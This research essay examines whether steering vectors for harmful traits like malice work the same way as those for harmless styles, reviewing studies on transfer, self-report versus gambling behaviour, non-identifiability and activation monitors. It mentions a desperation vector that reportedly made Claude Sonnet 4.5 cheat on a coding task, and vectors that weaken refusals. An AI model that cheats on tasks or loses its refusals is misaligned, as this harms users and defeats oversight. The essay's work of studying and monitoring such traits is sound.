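Adding a vector clearly changes how a model writes, in harmless and harmful ways. But a trait should show in more than one setting. We wouldn't say someone had a sense of humour if they were funny only when asked for a joke. Researchers usually test a vector on questions much like the ones they used to build it, so these tests give little evidence that the change would appear in other settings.

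Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, used the persona vector procedure to build vectors for 36 writing preferences, such as similes, rhyme and a formal tone, in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They tuned each vector's layer and strength on short general questions, then applied it while the model summarised documents or wrote emails. Many vectors lost much of their effect, especially in summaries. The vectors for writing in the second person and for dividing text under headings transferred badly in both models. But the tweet vector, one of the weakest on the short questions, became much more effective, perhaps because a tweet is already a kind of summary.

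GPT-4.1-mini scored the short answers from 0 to 100, while GPT-4o scored the summaries and emails from −2 to 2, so part of the apparent loss may come from the change in judge and scale. All 36 preferences concern style, so we can't tell whether malice would transfer better or worse than a formal tone. The study is more useful on combinations. Adding two vectors at once lowered the average trait score by 15.7 to 40.1 points, depending on the model and the method, so harmless styles interfere with each other, as hostile traits did in Zeng and colleagues' pairs.

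Steering can also change a model's description of itself without changing its behavior. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* tested this in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models played two gambling games, choosing how many cards to turn over or how far to pump up a balloon, and answered two questionnaires about themselves. The researchers built vectors from several sources and counted an effect only if it was far larger than the effects of random vectors. The table counts combinations of method, model and test.

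| Source of the vector | Clear effects on gambling | Clear effects on self-description |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a person's character | 0 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| The model's own choices in the games | 16 of 16 | Weak and inconsistent |
| Instructions to take or avoid risks | 11 of 16 | 24 of 32 |

A model steered with a persona vector, one of the description-based methods, may describe itself as a daredevil but gamble no differently. Instructions seemed to affect both self-description and gambling, but only 32% of the effect on gambling remained when the researchers removed components for surface cues, such as a preference for large quantities. The vectors built from the model's own choices kept just 7% of their effect when the model switched games, so they hardly captured a general taste for risk either. The researchers also combined a vector for gambling with the reverse of one for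 self-description, which moved the models' words and actions in opposite directions in 77% of cases.

For many traits, though, writing is the behaviour. A model that flatters its user is sycophantic whatever it would say on a questionnaire. This is truer of humour than of malice, because a model can write spiteful remarks and still handle the user's files with care, or write kindly and mishandle them. Some vectors do affect actions. For example, a desperation vector reportedly made Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheat more on a coding task. Researchers need to check actions separately for each trait, and for harmful traits the actions usually matter most. The gambling games required only single decisions, so they don't show how steering towards risk would affect a long task.

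### Does the vector represent the trait?

Even if a vector makes a model malicious in every setting, the model may rely on a different internal representation when it is malicious without steering. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) separates the model's own representation of a concept from the "concept operator", the vector or matrix that a researcher computes to act on that representation. Methods differ in how closely they assume the two match.

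Subtracting averages always gives a vector, but not every such vector steers the model, and researchers can partly predict which ones will. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering tended to work better when the differences between individual pairs of examples pointed in a similar direction to their average. For example, if two pairs differ by (3, 1) and (3, −1), the average is (3, 0), and each difference has a cosine of 0.95 with it. If they differ by (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0), and the cosines are only 0.32.

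*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that steering also worked better for concepts that a linear readout could recover. Measurements on a small Qwen model predicted how strongly the same concepts would steer an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with a correlation of 0.85. When only a nonlinear readout could recover a concept, the model had the information, but steering with a difference in means did not work. Successful steering is therefore some evidence that the model encodes the concept along a line. It isn't clear how far this holds for character traits, since Bas and Novak found almost no such link.

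Steering could also produce a trait by a route that the model doesn't normally use, so it doesn't establish how the trait arises without steering. A harmful answer under steering doesn't show that the vector represents harm, because steering with a random vector, or with one intended for something harmless, can also weaken a model's refusals.

Even when an intervention clearly works, researchers can credit the wrong part of it. Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, studied one with three components:

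h′ = m + β(h − m) − βC(h − m)

Here m is the average activation over answers that show the trait, β is a scale factor, and C is a matrix fitted to the way those activations vary. In principle, C shrinks an activation along the directions most typical of the trait. With settings taken from earlier work, C shrank no direction by more than 17%, and β then doubled the result, so deviations from the average grew by at least 66% in every direction.

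To find out what the matrix added, Razdan and Balamurugan ran the intervention with and without it on sycophancy, hallucination, optimism and apathy in three models, keeping m and β the same. In all 12 combinations of model and trait, the average score differed by at most 5.25 points, and every difference was within its margin of error. But 285 of the 480 pairs of answers were worded differently, so someone who compared only a few pairs could easily have decided that the matrix mattered.

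The margins don't rule out modest effects. The average m also contained information about the trait, so the result doesn't show that the models lack a representation of it. But the same doubt applies to an ordinary steering vector. A malice vector may have one component for malice and another for short, blunt sentences, and a judge's score for the whole vector doesn't show which component caused the effect.

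### Different vectors with the same effect

Several vectors might produce the same behaviour, in which case successful steering can't tell us which of them, if any, the model uses. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove a version of this for weak steering, where the change in the output is roughly proportional to the change in the activation:

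change in output ≈ αJv

The matrix J records how strongly each output depends on each number in the activation. Suppose some vector n has no effect on the output, so Jn = 0. Then J(v + n) = Jv, so steering with v + n has the same effect as steering with v.

Steering experiments can't always justify comparing traits by cosine. Suppose a model's output depends only on the first two of three numbers. Let v = (1, 0, 0) be a vector for humour and w = (0, 1, 0) a vector for malice, so their cosine is 0. Adding (0, 0, 3), which doesn't affect the output, to both gives (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3), whose cosine is 0.9. Steering with the new vectors has the same effects as steering with the old ones, so it can't show which cosine describes the model.

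How serious this is depends on how much of the activation space has no effect on the output for any prompt, which Venkatesh and Kurapath did not measure directly. They found that activations in Llama-3.1-8B varied appreciably along only about 60 of 4,096 directions. But an output can be sensitive to a direction in which activations rarely vary, and they acknowledge that they have not shown that the directions with little variation are the same ones that have no effect on the output.

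Their experiments are less decisive than the proof. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, they added random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness, and the trait scores barely changed. But the random vectors had a length of 1 and may have been much shorter than the steering vectors. In a separate test with matched lengths, the extra vector shifted the model's raw next-token scores 54 to 105% as much as the steering vector had, so the outputs were far from identical.

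The researchers also built a second vector for each trait from the direction along which activations varied most. Its cosine similarity with the first ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the two gave similar trait scores. The two vectors may therefore be interchangeable, but similar scores could also mean that neither moved the score much. None of the five traits was malicious, so the study doesn't show whether harmful traits have more or fewer interchangeable vectors than harmless ones.

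A difference in means, however, comes from activations that the model produced while showing the trait, so it is not an arbitrary choice among equivalent vectors. Researchers can also remove a direction, which can distinguish vectors that have the same effect when added. Suppose an unsteered model has the activation (5, 2, 0) while joking, and its humour depends on the first number. Removing the direction of (1, 0, 0) leaves (0, 2, 0), and the humour disappears. Removing the direction of (1, 0, 3) leaves (4.5, 2, −1.5), and most of the humour stays, although adding either vector had the same effect.

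Removal experiments therefore support the second premise much better than further steering successes would. Researchers have run them on both a learned preference for cats and misalignment, but the methods differ too much for us to compare the effect sizes.

### A philosophical test

Philosophers of cognitive science usually require more than a successful intervention before they say that a system represents something. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) draws on their work to propose three criteria. A pattern of activations represents a property of the input if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property.

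Harding includes the last criterion because a representation should help explain a model's failures as well as its successes. In one of Harding's invented examples, a model wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that the model has represented "waltzes" as a verb. Harding describes the criteria as building blocks for a theory, not as strict conditions, but they still help to show what steering leaves out. A classifier can test whether activations carry information about a trait, but testing whether the model uses that information requires removing it and leaving the rest of the activation unchanged.

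*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that these criteria tie representation to a particular task, which makes the resulting claims less general. It also rejects the misrepresentation criterion. The tie to a task seems useful for comparing traits, because a direction could represent risk-taking when a model fills in a questionnaire but play no part when the same model gambles.

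### Representing malice and being malicious

Harding's criteria apply to properties of the input, such as whether a character in a story is malicious, whereas a disposition is a property of the model's own behaviour. A model with no disposition to scam people may still need a good representation of malice to recognise a scam.

Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, studied the malice a model attributes to someone else. In their scenario, Dr Bauer learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services nobody provided, and either keeps quiet or reports it. The open model Gemma 4 12B rated how much Dr Bauer was motivated by duty, concern for others, self-interest and a wish to harm. When he reported the fraud, Gemma rated his concern for others higher than human participants did, and his selfish and malicious motives lower.

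Wu and Shi then checked whether these ratings matched the model's activations. They trained a linear classifier for each motive on short texts that stated why someone had acted. They put its readings and the model's ratings on one scale, with 1 for texts that state the motive and 0 for texts that state its opposite. These are the values when Dr Bauer reported the fraud inside the clinic:

| Motive | Reading from activations | Model's rating |
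|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Wish to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 |

For self-interest and the wish to harm, the differences between the model's ratings and the readings were within the margin of error, so the researchers found no sign that the model was detecting malice and leaving it out of its ratings. The model could represent malice, since the reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01 when the text said outright that Dr Bauer wanted to harm his colleague. For the benevolent motives, the ratings were well above the readings. A near-zero reading rules out only a signal along the classifier's direction, and the model could represent the motive in some other way.

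Steering also changed these ratings. Adding a vector for the wish to harm raised both malevolent ratings to about the human level. Steering against concern for others also lowered that rating smoothly, but the rating for duty hardly moved until it suddenly dropped. How smoothly a motive's rating changed did not depend simply on whether the motive was good or bad.

After steering, Gemma attributed more malice to Dr Bauer. The experiment didn't test whether Gemma's own conduct had become more malicious, and we shouldn't assume it had, because a reader can grow suspicious of a character without becoming spiteful.

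A model could still behave maliciously by drawing on what it has learned about malicious people, as GPT-4o's toxic persona feature suggests. Researchers could test this in Gemma by adding Wu and Shi's vector while the model answers ordinary questions and having judges score its answers for spite.

### Does the same form mean the same kind?

Even if vectors do represent traits, it doesn't follow that the traits differ only in degree. Researchers have found directions for cities, coding errors and honesty. *Representation Engineering* (2023) extracted representations of probability, morality, emotion, lying and power-seeking within a single framework. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) steered Qwen3 models towards refusing requests, so a protective behaviour can have this format as well. Nobody concludes from this shared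 format that San Francisco and a coding error differ only in degree.

Strictly, two traits differ in degree when one is more of the same quantity than the other, as may be true of rage and irritation. If the directions for humour and malice are perpendicular, moving any distance along one produces no movement along the other, so the two traits can share a format and still be separate.

A looser reading is that both traits depend on the same sort of mechanism, though perhaps to different extents. Traits would then differ in kind if one depended on a mechanism that the other lacked. This is the more plausible reading, but steerability is weak evidence for it. Bayes' rule shows why:

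new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if same kind) / (probability of the evidence if different kinds)

Finding that both harmless and harmful traits can be steered is weak evidence that they take the same form. Suppose the probability of this result is 0.95 if they take the same form and 0.90 if they don't. These numbers are invented, but the second should be high because many unrelated concepts can be steered. If we start from even odds, the result moves them to 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06 to 1, a probability of 51%. Ten independent results would raise it only to 63%, and results from the same method in similar models are not independent.

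### What the shared format does tell us

The same evidence counts for much more against the idea that harmful dispositions need a special mechanism that simple steering can't reach. If steering had a 30% chance of working when such a mechanism was needed and a 95% chance when it wasn't, someone who started at even odds would end up 76% confident that it wasn't needed. These numbers are invented too, but anyone who expected steering to fail at producing malice should be surprised by how readily a vector can produce it. Safety training doesn't always prevent this, since an evil vector from an amoral version of gpt-oss-20b also worked on the original model.

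A shared format also lets developers monitor harmless and harmful traits with one tool. They scale a trait's direction to length 1, call it u, and, while the model runs, compute h · u, where h is the model's activation. The same code could track flattery, malice and an unwanted fondness for goblins.

Subbiah and colleagues warn that such monitoring may be unreliable on text unlike the examples used to build the vector. Failing to detect malice in a model with access to someone's files could be serious, whereas missing an unwanted joke rarely matters. A monitor for malice therefore needs stricter testing on new tasks than a monitor for humour, even if both work in exactly the same way.

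### A matched experiment

In existing comparisons, the harmless and harmful traits differ in more than harmfulness. Good traits can seem impossible to steer because their scores are already near the maximum. Most of the evidence for shared attention heads comes from traits that researchers elicited with prompts. The studies of learned vectors for cats and for misalignment used different models and data. A fairer test would train one harmless and one harmful trait into copies of the same model.

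Goofiness and spite would be suitable traits because both are rare in an assistant and can appear in an answer on almost any subject. The researchers would first check that the original model scores about equally low on each, say below 5 out of 100. They would then prepare 5,000 goofy and 5,000 spiteful answers to the same questions, matched for length and factual accuracy, and fine-tune one copy of the model on each set with identical settings. A third copy, trained on ordinary answers, would show what fine-tuning does by itself. Because one trait might take longer to learn, they would compare the goofy and spiteful copies when each scored 60 for its own trait.

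The researchers would next compute each trained copy's average change in activations from the original model and subtract the ordinary copy's change. They would also repeat each intervention with random vectors of the same length. The table shows which results would favour a difference in degree, in the looser sense, or in kind.

| Test | Favours degree | Favours kind |
|---|---|---|
| Add the average change to the original model | Reproduces similar shares of both traits | Reproduces goofiness but little spite |
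| Reset that direction in the trained copy | Removes similar shares of both traits | Removes goofiness but leaves most of the spite |
| Move to tasks unlike the training data | Both traits weaken at a similar rate | Only one trait spreads widely |
| Have each copy continue an opening in its trained manner | Both copies become less likely to break off | Only the spiteful copy does |

Resetting the direction would be the most informative test, because it examines what the trained model uses without steering. Suppose the chance that resetting removes similar shares of both traits is 0.7 if the traits differ in degree and 0.2 if they differ in kind. Seeing that result would then raise the probability that they differ in degree from 50% to 78%, whereas showing that both traits can be steered would raise it only to 51%.

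The researchers should score both copies for both traits, and for misalignment more generally, because harmless but odd training data can also make a model misaligned. They should also test actions, such as editing a user's files. Differences in actions would be harder to interpret, because spite gives a model a reason to damage a file and goofiness mostly doesn't, so the two traits could lead to different actions even if they rely on the same sort of mechanism.

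Repeating the experiment on a version of the model without safety training would help to explain any difference. If spite resisted removal only in the safety-trained version, the cause would probably be an interaction between that training and spite rather than a property of all harmful traits. The researchers would also need to test other pairs of traits, such as passion and contempt, because goofiness and spite differ in many ways besides harmfulness.
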